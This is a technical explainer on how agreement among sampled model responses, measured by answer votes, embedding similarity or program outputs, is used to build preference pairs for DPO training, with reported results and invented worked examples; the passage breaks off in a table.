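# Choosing consistency metrics for selecting response pairs in preference training data

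## How agreement between responses becomes training data

In preference training, usually a late stage of a language model's development, the model learns from comparisons between responses. The data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "better" (the chosen response) and the other "worse" (the rejected response). Neither response has to be perfect, which makes pairs useful for open-ended writing, where a prompt rarely has only one good response, as the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) points out.

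The labels can come from people, an answer key or another model. Where none of these is available or good enough, some developers sample many responses to a prompt and treat agreement among them as a sign of quality. They label the response that agrees most with the rest as chosen. This requires a consistency metric, a rule that scores how much one response agrees with the others. A metric might count two responses as agreeing if they end in the same number, if they are programs that produce the same outputs, or if a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector, gives them nearly the same vector. These metrics can rank the same responses differently, so the choice of metric can change what the trained model learns.

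### What training does with a pair

A common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a more complex and often unstable procedure, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used methods. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is:

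L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y after prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO began.
- σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
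- β is a positive constant that the developer sets. The larger it is, the smaller the departure from the reference model that satisfies the loss.

At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and L is log 2, or about 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1 and L falls to 0.31. L depends only on the difference between these two changes, so it would also fall to 0.31 if the log-probability of the chosen response dropped by 5 and that of the rejected response by 15.

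Each training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with the same weight, β σ(−m), where m is the expression inside σ. The weight is largest when the model currently ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, which is desirable if the label is right. But the loss doesn't check the label, so an inverted pair, whose chosen response is actually the worse one, pushes the model in the wrong direction. This push is strongest when the model has begun to rank the better response higher.

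### Pairs without human labels

Human comparisons take money and time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a Cantonese reasoning model, reports collecting none for lack of resources. Its developers sampled four responses per prompt, scored them mainly with a judge model (a language model that grades responses) and with measures of language and length, and paired the highest-scoring eligible response with the lowest-scoring of the rest. This yielded 12,204 pairs for the smaller of their two models. Large projects do much the same. The Index developers assembled more than 100,000 pairs, using a reward model to score the writing samples and manual annotation for instructions with explicit constraints.

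Language models had proved weak judges of their own answers to hard problems with a single correct solution. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the judge with a count of how many responses reached the same final answer.

Before agreement between responses was used to create training data, it was used to improve the answers of models that were already trained. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning before answering, sampled 40 responses to each question and returned the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency. It rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning may differ but reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach many different answers. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems,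 Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters got 56.5% right with a single response and 74.4% with the vote. Weighting each vote by the model's own length-adjusted probability for the response did no better, at 74.1%.

The correct answer can win a vote without a majority if it is more common than any single wrong answer. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the correct answer will almost always be the most common in a large enough sample. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, that answer tends to win, and sampling more responses makes this more likely. Voting also cannot select an answer that the model never gives. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller model, UL2-20B, on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, and it scored 0.0% both with and without voting.

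### The general recipe

Turning agreement into training data takes a few steps:

1. Sample k responses to a prompt from the model. These form the candidate pool.
2. Score each response by its agreement with the others.
3. Take the response with the highest score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected.
4. Optionally, drop the prompt if even the best response has too little support.

The score in step 2 is usually an average. For response yᵢ it is

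s(yᵢ) = (1/(k−1)) Σ G(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over every other response yⱼ in the pool,

where G is the consistency metric applied to two responses. If G is 1 for equal final answers and 0 otherwise, s rises with the number of votes, and the highest score belongs to the commonest answer. If G is the cosine of the angle between two embedding vectors, s is a mean cosine. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, build pairs in this second way for translation and summarisation; they divide by the size of the pool instead of k−1, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

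The formula comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older technique that chooses the output with the lowest expected error, using the model's other outputs in place of the unknown truth. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that self-consistency is a special case of this technique. It also fits into the same framework methods that compare programs by execution, texts by shared word sequences and sentences by cosine similarity. These methods differ most visibly in G, so the choice of metric matters a lot.

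Self-consistency decoding only needs the ranking to put a good response at the top, and Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures measure only that top response. Training on preference pairs also requires a worse response at the bottom. Low agreement may indicate an error, but it may also indicate a correct response that took an unusual route.

### Equivalence rules and similarity scores

A developer first has to decide which part of each response to compare. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) calls this part the "comparison unit". It is the extracted answer for maths prompts and the whole response for open-ended prompts, which have no short answer to extract. A task-matched metric compares only what decides success on the task, such as the final answer or a program's output.

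The next decision is how to compare the units. An equivalence rule gives a yes-or-no result. Under final-answer equality, two responses agree if the answers extracted from them are the same. Under behavioural equivalence, they agree if they do the same thing, as when two programs return the same outputs on the same inputs. If matches carry over (when A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C), the rule sorts the pool into clusters, and the size of each cluster is its vote count. A response's vote share is the fraction of the pool that agrees with it, including itself. A share of 0.6 always means three responses in five, so developers can set an agreement threshold, the lowest vote share at which they keep a prompt for training.

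Exact matching records only whether a response's final answer is identical to the majority answer. When the majority answer is 32, it treats 31.9 and 7 as equally wrong, and it treats two responses that end in 32 as equally good, even if one used sound reasoning and the other reached 32 by luck. It can also separate answers that mean the same thing. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) describes a physics question on which six of ten sampled answers were correct. The six expressed the same quantity in different notation, some with stray remarks attached, and no two of the ten strings were identical. Exact matching produced a ten-way tie, and the tiebreak picked a wrong answer. Better cleaning of the strings would have matched some of the equivalent answers, but it would not help with summaries or translations, where two good responses seldom match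 word for word and every response is likely to get only one vote.

Embedding similarity, the cosine between two responses' vectors, is near 1 when the vectors point the same way and lower as they diverge. Averaging each response's similarity to the others in the pool gives a ranking even when no two responses are identical, and the response nearest the centre ranks first. This use relies on the hypothesis, stated by Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, that responses with compatible meanings gather in the same region of the embedding space, while inconsistent or poor ones lie scattered at its edges. Counting matching answers also relies on errors being scattered, but embedding similarity measures agreement by distance instead of a count.

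No particular cosine similarity marks the point where two responses agree, so there is no natural vote share, and a mean of 0.87 may be high for one prompt and low for another. Clustering the vectors can make it possible to count votes again. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* describes one procedure, which merges nearby responses step by step, cuts the resulting tree at its largest gap and returns the most central member of the largest cluster. But where to cut the tree is a design choice, which checking whether two numerical answers are equal doesn't require.

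The more serious difficulty is knowing what the agreement score measures. Bertsch and colleagues warn that selection by agreement inherits the weaknesses of its metric, citing cases from machine translation. Selecting with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, favoured short sentences. Selecting with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, led to more errors in names and numbers because COMET was not sensitive enough to them. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that some of these metrics are also asymmetric, so the score of A against B can differ from that of B against A. Cosine similarity is symmetric, but it has a problem with long responses. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they embedded the full reasoning instead of only the final answer, because the responses shared so much text that their vectors became hard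 to tell apart.

### Agreement with the pool and distance within a pair

Agreement with the whole pool decides which response is labeled better. Similarity matters again later in making preference data, because how much the two responses in a pair differ affects what the model learns from them, regardless of which one is labeled better.

*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), a project on helping people reframe how they explain events, scored and filtered responses in separate steps. An evaluator model scored the sampled responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a pair if their scores differed by at least 0.5. Another step removed near-duplicates, defined as texts with a ROUGE-L overlap above 0.95. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process for a Japanese model family. A judge's scores determined which response was better, and a second rule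 then dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit the influence of length on training. The two filters measure similarity and length, not quality. Scoring and filtering are also separate when the scores come from agreement between responses instead of a judge.

The distance between two responses matters even when the label is right, because DPO acts on every difference between them, relevant or not. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) distinguishes the differences a developer wants the model to learn, such as greater accuracy, from noisy ones, such as a change of writing style in the answer to a factual question. Noisy differences are a reason to choose pairs that are close together, but pairs can also be too close. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that when the two responses have very similar representations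 inside the model, DPO can lower the probability of both. The loss permits this because it depends only on the gap between the two responses' probabilities. The paper calls this effect likelihood displacement, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similarity of meaning within the pair as an important cause.

A mean-cosine ranking chooses the response at the centre of the pool and rejects one at the edge, so it tends to produce pairs that are far apart in wording, whether or not the developer intends it. A vote gives the developer more freedom, because any member of the largest cluster can be the chosen response, whether it is close to the rejected response or far from it.

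### An invented example: the pens

This example and its cosines are invented. The prompt is "There are three boxes of 12 pens. Four pens are given away. How many are left?" The correct answer is 3 × 12 − 4 = 32. A model produces five responses. The first three, r1, r2 and r3, use the same wording and differ only in their arithmetic. Response r1 is correct, r2 adds the four pens instead of subtracting them, and r3 makes a multiplication error. Response r4 solves the problem with algebra, and r5 uses a few lines of code.

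The cosines are .97 for r1 and r2, .95 for r1 and r3, and .98 for r2 and r3. For r4, they are .81 with r1 and r2, .80 with r3, and .76 with r5. For r5, they are .73 with each of r1, r2, and r3.

| Response | Form | Answer | Vote share | Mean cosine with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | shared wording | 32 | 3/5 | .865 |
| r2 | shared wording | 40 | 1/5 | .8725 |
| r3 | shared wording | 30 | 1/5 | .865 |
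| r4 | algebra | 32 | 3/5 | .795 |
| r5 | code | 32 | 3/5 | .7375 |

Under final-answer equality, 32 has three votes and the other answers have one each. The chosen response is r1, r4 or r5, and the rejected one is r2 or r3. The preference is correct in every possible pair.

Mean cosine gives its highest score, (.97 + .98 + .81 + .73)/4 = .8725, to r2, whose answer is wrong, and its lowest, (.73 + .73 + .73 + .76)/4 = .7375, to r5, whose answer is right. The pair is therefore inverted, and DPO would raise the probability of a response that ends in 40 and lower that of a correct program. Because the two responses also differ in form, DPO would have the unintended effect of pushing the model away from code and towards prose.

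Identical texts would have a cosine of 1. Among the three responses with the same wording, a different answer lowers the cosine by at most .05, while a change from prose to algebra or code lowers it by .19 to .27. So the ranking follows the form of the responses, and r2 comes first because it happens to lie between r1 and r3.

Removing outliers first does not fix the pair. Jiang and colleagues keep only the largest cluster of responses before computing the means. If that cluster consisted of r1, r2 and r3, the means would be .96, .975 and .965, so the chosen response would still be r2 and the rejected one would now be r1, which is correct. This doesn't count against their method for translation, where quality seldom depends on one number. For the pens problem, embedding only the extracted answers is more promising. The three 32s would then have identical vectors, and the difference between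 prose and code would no longer affect the comparison.

The example shows what can happen but not how often. Its main assumption, that changing a number barely moves a sentence's vector, has some support. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that were identical except for a number. One question asked who owned over 15% of a company, and the answers gave an investor's stake as 20% or 5%. An embedding model passed if its vector for the right answer was closer to its vector for the question. Thirteen models averaged 54% over several number formats, where guessing gives 50%. A model from the SimCSE family, which Jiang and colleagues also drew on for their embeddings, scored 51.3% on the version with plain whole numbers. These results make the cosines for r1, r2 and r3 plausible but don't measure them,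 because the test compares answers with a question rather than with each other. A model could also fail the test by mishandling "over 15%", even if its vectors did register the difference between 20 and 5.

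## Final-answer equality in mathematics and logic puzzles

Final-answer equality suits problems with one correct answer that a program can find in the response. Prasad and colleagues used this metric to build preference pairs in their method, ScPO. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models on GSM8K, MATH (high-school competition problems) and ZebraLogic (1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and, for example, what each person drinks).

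### How ScPO makes and weights its pairs

ScPO follows the general recipe, with votes as the score. If ans(y) is the final answer that a program extracts from response y, the number of votes for y is

V(y) = Σ 1[ans(yₘ) = ans(y)], summed over all k responses,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. The chosen response, y⁺, has the most votes and the rejected one, y⁻, the fewest. If several responses share the winning answer, ScPO picks one of them at random. Prasad and colleagues state the agreement threshold in votes, so 0.5k requires half of the responses to agree.

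Pairs with a larger vote margin count for more in training:

w = (V(y⁺) − V(y⁻)) / k

L = −w log σ(m) − (αw / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x)

In this loss, m is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, |y⁺| is the length of the chosen response, and α is a constant, set to 1 in these experiments. The first term is the DPO loss multiplied by w. The second term falls as the chosen response becomes more probable, which counters DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses. In the pens example, 32 has three of the five votes and each wrong answer has one, so w = (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. If the two responses have the same number of votes, w is 0 and the pair has no effect.

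Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds of this training, using the model from the first round to write the responses for the second and as its reference model. A third round added less than one point. They sampled eight responses per maths problem, plus eight more at a setting that makes outputs more varied, because a trained model's answers matched so often that it was hard to find a response to reject. The model also wrote new problems in the style of the existing ones. Nobody had to solve these, since the threshold removed any problem on which too few responses gave the same answer.

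### Accuracy after training

The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved with a single response. Training lasted two rounds unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Training of Llama-3 8B | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.17 | 14.46 | 11.6 |
| Pairs from a reward model | 50.11 | 18.08 | 11.3 (one round) |
| Imitation of majority-answer responses | 56.71 | 16.96 | 16.8 |
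| ScPO, one round | 61.03 | 17.36 | 17.0 |
| ScPO, two rounds | 63.91 | 19.72 | 18.1 |
| Pairs from an answer key | 64.29 | 20.32 | – |

On both maths sets, ScPO came within 0.6 points of training with the answer key, but it used more data. In the second round, ScPO used about 6,500 pairs on GSM8K and 3,700 on MATH, most of them from problems the model had written, while the answer-key method used 5,700 and 3,000. The result shows that voting can make up for the missing answer key by drawing on problems that don't have one, but not that a pair made by voting is as useful as a pair made with the key. Combining the two sources gave the best results, 66.64% on GSM8K and 20.48% on MATH.

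Some of the gain over the starting model may come from learning to present answers in the requested format, because the maths experiments began with a base model, which had no training in following instructions. Comparing ScPO with imitation, in the third row of the table, helps account for this, because imitation also teaches the format and uses majority answers, but without rejected responses. ScPO scored 7.2 points higher than imitation on GSM8K and 2.8 points higher on MATH.

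Prasad and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the maths experiments with Llama-3.1 8B, but the gaps changed. On GSM8K, ScPO reached 64.22%, compared with 60.04% with the reward model and 65.50% with the answer key. Its lead over the reward model was 4.2 points, down from 13.8. On MATH, ScPO scored 23.20%, above the answer-key model's 22.86%.

The ZebraLogic result needs more caution because only the test puzzles are public. The model therefore trained on the same puzzles used to measure its accuracy, although it never had their solutions. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, a third round based on test questions reached 65.35%, compared with 64.21% for one based on training questions, which suggests that training on test questions helps a little. The 6.5-point gain on ZebraLogic is much larger than that difference, but it may still overstate how much the model would improve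 on new puzzles.

### How much agreement to require

Raising the agreement threshold improves the pairs but leaves fewer of them. Prasad and colleagues measured this trade-off on MATH after one round, using the answer key only to check the pairs. The accuracy gap is the percentage of chosen responses that are correct minus the percentage of rejected responses that are.

| Threshold | Votes needed out of 8 | Accuracy gap (points) | Pairs | Test accuracy (%) |
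|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1k | 1 | 18 | 6,700 | 15.44 |
| 0.3k | 3 | 44 | 2,400 | 16.34 |
| 0.5k | 4 | 57 | 1,800 | 17.36 |
| 0.7k | 6 | 68 | 700 | 14.76 |

With eight responses, a threshold of 0.1k removes nothing, since every response has at least its own vote. The first row therefore shows the results without a filter. The chosen response is right only slightly more often than the rejected one, and training adds just one point to the starting model's 14.46%.

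A rough calculation shows why accuracy peaks in the middle. A correctly ordered pair adds to the accuracy gap, an inverted pair subtracts from it, and a pair of two wrong answers leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the gap by the number of pairs therefore gives the surplus of correctly ordered pairs over inverted ones. Assuming the gap is the same for problems the model wrote, which have no answer key, the surplus is about 1,210, 1,060, 1,030 and 480 from the lowest threshold to the highest. Raising the threshold from 0.1k to 0.5k discards almost three-quarters of the pairs but only 15% of the surplus, so most of what it removes is noise. Raising it further to 0.7k cuts the remaining surplus by more than half.

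The best threshold therefore depends on how many problems are available and how consistent the model's answers are. Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7k on GSM8K and 0.6k on MATH for the second round, when the model was more consistent. The table comes from one model and one dataset. With 5,000 test problems, chance can easily move each accuracy figure by half a point, so the fall at 0.7k is better established than the difference between 0.3k and 0.5k.

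Weighting pairs by vote margin also helped, but less. Compared with giving every pair a weight of 1, it raised single-response accuracy by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH after the first round, and by 1.3 and 1.0 after the second. With voting over eight responses at test time, the weighted loss scored higher in three of the four comparisons. The unweighted loss scored higher only after the second round on MATH, with 25.58% against 24.58%.

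### Votes compared with a reward model

The reward model in these experiments was ArmoRM, which scores each response. To see why training on pairs chosen with its scores produced a weaker model, Prasad and colleagues checked how often each metric ranked a correct response above an incorrect one.

| Problems | Metric | Correct order (%) | Tie (%) | Inverted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | votes | 66.3 | 25.9 | 7.8 |
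| GSM8K | ArmoRM | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| MATH | votes | 49.8 | 38.3 | 11.8 |
| MATH | ArmoRM | 66.6 | 1.0 | 32.4 |
| ZebraLogic | votes | 66.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| ZebraLogic | ArmoRM | 53.9 | 5.6 | 40.5 |

On GSM8K and MATH, ArmoRM put more pairs in the correct order than voting did. But it also reversed more than twice as many, because it almost always scores one response higher, while voting often produces ties, which ScPO ignores. Excluding each method's ties, voting was right on 89% of pairs in GSM8K and 81% in MATH, compared with 81% and 67% for ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM had the advantage of training on both datasets' training problems. On ZebraLogic, which was new to ArmoRM, it was right on only 57% of pairs, again excluding ties, compared with 81% for voting.

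The ties are a drawback because they leave fewer pairs to train on. After one round on MATH, the model trained on ArmoRM's 6,400 pairs scored 18.06%, slightly ahead of ScPO's 17.36%, and ScPO overtook it only in the second round. The vote-margin weighting doesn't explain ScPO's lead on GSM8K, since the unweighted version scored 62.62%, still 12.5 points above the model trained on ArmoRM's pairs.

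Voting also needs a large enough pool of responses. Prasad and colleagues used Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 when the ordering is perfect, to measure how well vote counts ranked correct responses above incorrect ones. On GSM8K, Somers' D was 0.39 with two responses per problem, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen. With only two or four responses, few answers get more than one vote.

### When two answers count as the same

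Before counting votes, a program has to find the final answer in each response and decide which answers are equal. Suppose five of eight responses end in 2/3, one ends in `\frac{2}{3}` (the same fraction written in LaTeX) and two end in 3/4, which is wrong. A program that compares characters finds three different answers. It chooses one of the five responses ending in 2/3 and rejects the LaTeX response, which has the fewest votes. Both are correct, so the pair teaches the model to prefer one notation. If the program first converts every fraction to a standard form, a step called normalisation, the correct answer has six votes and the rejected response ends in 3/4. The weight w is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to detect that the first pair is useless.

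Splits like this are common. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, examined 64 stored responses to each of 500 MATH problems from a small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Even with a dedicated maths parser, the correct responses split into more than one group on 123 problems. On one, four responses gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5, and the parser counted these as different answers. Merging all the correct forms would have raised the accuracy of a nine-response vote only slightly, from 54.92% to 55.76%. Splits affect preference pairs more than votes, because a pair also needs a losing response, and a correct answer written in an unusual form is likely to have few votes, so it could be chosen as that response.

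Extraction can matter much more than normalisation. When Gui and colleagues replaced the parser with a simpler rule that takes only the last boxed expression in a response, 36.5% of responses had no usable answer and accuracy fell from 54.92% to 37.36%. The same change lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points for a further-trained version of the model, which nearly always boxed its answers. So a simple extraction rule may be adequate for a trained model but still damage the first round of data from a base model.

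Developers also have to decide what to do with responses that have no readable answer. If these count as equal to one another, they can form the largest group and win the vote. Gui and colleagues found an extreme case in Vicuna-13B's responses to Snarks, a task with two answer options. Voting accuracy was 68.29% when unreadable responses were left out of the vote and 19.18% when they all counted as the same wrong answer. In ScPO, counting them as the same answer could lead to a response with no readable answer being used as the chosen response.

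Automatic checkers usually compare a response with an answer key, but they can also compare two responses. Rule-based checkers are much more likely to split a group of equal answers than to merge different ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such tools, reports that rule-based maths checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but on average recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions they recognise 35% to 58%. A trivial difference can make them miss a match. In an example from *TinyV* (2025), one answer writes infinity with a plus sign and the other without.

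A language model can make the comparison instead. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 model and the rule-based checker Math-Verify disagreed about answers such as equations, sets and matrices. Human labels matched o3's judgment in 94% of them. This is a good reason to use a model for complicated answers, though the sample contains only disagreements and so excludes errors that the two share.

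Extracted answers can also be compared by their embeddings. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on olympiad problems, selecting answers by a vote over 64 responses, weighted by each one's estimated chance of being correct. Accuracy was 32.1% when SymPy, a computer algebra program, decided which answers were equal. It fell to 30.1% when two answers counted as equal if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.85, a rule that matched SymPy's decisions 89.4% of the time. Random decisions about equality gave 24.6%. Embeddings of short answers thus preserve most of the benefit of voting, but where a program can test equality directly, they lower accuracy and offer no advantage in return.

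### Whole tables as answers

A ZebraLogic solution is a table with a row for each house and a column for each attribute. Prasad and colleagues counted two solutions as equal only if every cell matched, which is rare. If a model filled in each of 12 cells correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get only 28% of its tables entirely right. Prasad and colleagues therefore sampled 16 responses per puzzle instead of eight and, in the first round, required only two matching tables. Even so, only about 400 of the 1,000 original puzzles provided training pairs.

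When whole tables did match, the match was informative. Somers' D was 0.92 on ZebraLogic, higher than on GSM8K (0.80) or MATH (0.68), probably because a table can be filled in wrongly in so many ways that two responses seldom make exactly the same mistakes. On a question with only two options, by contrast, all wrong answers agree.

A puzzle counts as solved only if the whole table is right, so matching whole tables fits the task better than comparing cell by cell, though comparing cells would have produced more agreement. The results hint at the difference: between the first and second rounds, the percentage of puzzles solved rose from 17.0% to 18.1%, while the percentage of correct cells fell from 47.6% to 45.2%. Nearly all the progress was on easy puzzles. On hard ones, where a complete table is rarest, accuracy rose from 0.4% to 2.5% in the first round and then stopped rising.

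### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A response to the pens problem could miscalculate 3 × 12 as 34, subtract 2 instead of 4, and still end in 32. Because ScPO picks at random among responses with the winning answer, it could select this one as the chosen response. Both terms of the loss would then raise the probability of the whole response, including the two errors.

The accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens, because the tests also check only the final answer. But any such pairs did not prevent large gains in accuracy. That may be enough for a developer who only wants correct answers. If people will read the reasoning and rely on it, the developer also needs a separate check on the steps, because the metric compares only final answers.

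### Why accuracy records are not enough

Gui and colleagues show that how often a model is right can be a very poor guide to whether voting will work for making pairs. In their example, eight of 20 responses are correct, and the vote is among nine drawn at random. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the correct one wins 20.5% of the time. If they give 12 different answers, it wins 97.8% of the time, even though a log that marks each response only as right or wrong would be identical in both cases.

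Recording more detail about the responses reduces the uncertainty about voting accuracy. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, right-or-wrong labels left an uncertainty of 16 to 33 points, depending on the model. Adding the number of unreadable responses and the number of options reduced this to between 8 and 14 points. Recording how many responses gave each answer removes the uncertainty for the stored pool. ScPO already counts these votes, so keeping the counts takes little extra effort, and a developer can use them to try other thresholds later without sampling again.

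A threshold of one half would discard many problems whose most common answer is correct. Across 104 combinations of model and task, the accuracy of a nine-response vote exceeded the percentage of problems on which the correct answer won a majority by a median of 5.8 percentage points. In those extra cases, the correct answer came first, or tied for first, with less than half of the votes.

### Successors in 2026

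The closest successor to ScPO also pairs majority answers with minority answers, but it uses the vote share differently. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples 32 responses to each question and forms eight pairs. When the vote share is low, its loss puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks in the labeled order. DPO gives those pairs the least weight, so the update is milder. With Qwen2.5-3B, the full method raised accuracy from 34.3% to 45.8% on AMC competition problems and from 63.5% to 73.3% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. With a fixed setting in place of the vote share, it reached 42.0% and 72.3%. As in the ZebraLogic experiment, the models trained on the unlabeled test questions. Training collapsed in two of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

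*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) addresses a gap in ScPO's weighting, which compares the winning answer with the least popular one instead of the runner-up. If eight votes split 4, 3 and 1, the problem passes a threshold of one half and gets a weight of 0.375, yet the result would reverse if one response switched from the first answer to the second. The newer method, which uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, accepts a majority answer only if it has both a high vote share and a clear lead over the runner-up. Otherwise it treats no answer as correct.

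Other successors add a second source of evidence to the vote. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains the model to verify answers as well as produce them, *Dual Consensus* (2026) replaces the single vote with a two-stage vote, and *CoAct* (2026) searches for errors among the pairs with the highest agreement.

All of these methods need answers that a program or model can compare. Prasad and colleagues say their metric is limited on tasks where "a single final answer cannot be easily parsed", such as summarisation. For those tasks they suggest universal self-consistency, in which a language model reads the responses and selects the most consistent one.

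## Behavioural equivalence in code and workflows

A program's output depends on its input, so there is no single final answer to extract. Two correct programs may also share almost no text. To find the largest number in a list, one program might sort the list and return the last item, while another checks each item and keeps the largest so far. Behavioural equivalence groups these programs together because they return the same number for every list, whereas a text comparison would separate them.

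Two programs are equivalent only if they do the same thing on every valid input. There are usually too many inputs to try, so developers compare outputs on a chosen set, which can miss differences. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe ten sampled programs that all passed the public tests for a contest problem, though only seven were correct. On the list [0, 0, −1], a correct program returned 0 and one of the incorrect ones returned 1. They found this list using symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and searches for values that make two programs differ. The search has a time limit, and two programs count as equivalent if it finds no difference by then, so this method is also an approximation.

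### Choosing programs by their outputs

Developers first used agreement between outputs to decide which program to submit. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system that sampled up to a million programs per contest problem but could submit only ten. It discarded programs that failed the examples in the problem statement and ran the rest on inputs written by a separate model. The system then grouped programs with identical outputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. With 100,000 samples per problem, grouping raised the share of test problems solved from 27.7% to 29.6%.

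In *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the model writes expected outputs as well as inputs. Programs that pass the same tests form a group, and the group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. A large group that shares a bug can therefore lose to a smaller group that passes more tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, CodeT raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping by outputs alone, as AlphaCode did, reached 55.1%. *ZeroCoder* (2026) builds on CodeT's rule to train one model as both programmer and tester without labels, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) builds on it to discard invalid tests.

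Cho and colleagues compared several selection rules on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, using ten programs from each of seven models. Averaged over the models, a randomly chosen program was correct 56.5% of the time. Selection by embedding similarity reached 58.7%, CodeT 61.1% and their own method 64.7%. But their method also removes programs that fail the public examples, and without this filter its accuracy fell by 4.0 points, to slightly below CodeT's. Its lead over CodeT therefore seems to come from the filter rather than from its more thorough search for differences.

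### How PFPO makes pairs

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, used agreement between outputs to build preference pairs. Their method, PFPO, works as follows when the model in training supplies its own feedback:

1. A language model reads the problem and writes about ten test inputs, without expected outputs.
2. The model in training writes ten programs, and a computer runs each of them on every input.
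3. For each input, the most common output becomes the expected output.
4. Each program's score is its pass rate, the fraction of inputs on which it gives the expected output.

If there are K inputs i₁ to i_K, with expected outputs o₁ to o_K, the pass rate of program y is

r(y) = (1/K) Σ 1[y(iₖ) = oₖ], summed over all K inputs.

Two programs can form a pair if they meet both of these conditions:

r(y⁺) ≥ ε and r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) > σ

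The minimum score ε keeps poor programs from becoming the chosen response, and the minimum margin σ ensures that the chosen response scores clearly higher than the rejected one. For pairs of complete programs, Jiao and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and σ to 0.6. They did not require a perfect score because some expected outputs are wrong, and there may be no program that matches all of them.

Final-answer equality is a special case of this method. A maths problem counts as one test with an empty input, and extracting the answer replaces running the program. The expected output is the majority answer, so r is 1 for responses that give it and 0 for the rest. Every pair contains one response with the majority answer and one with a minority answer, much as in ScPO but without the weighting.

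PFPO sets conditions on the pass rate but not on how many programs agree on each expected output, so an output that three of ten programs agree on can count as much as one that nine agree on. Jiao and colleagues found that outputs were more reliable when more programs agreed on them, so a developer could also drop inputs on which agreement falls below a threshold.

### An invented example: the largest number

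Suppose a model writes four programs that should return the largest number in a list, and a developer runs them on three inputs.

| Program | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 5] | [−4, −2, −7] | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sorts the list and returns the last item | 3 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| B: keeps the largest so far, starting from the first item | 3 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| C: keeps the largest so far, starting from 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2/3 |
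| D: returns the last item without sorting | 2 | 5 | −7 | 1/3 |
| Expected output (most common) | 3 | 5 | −2 | |

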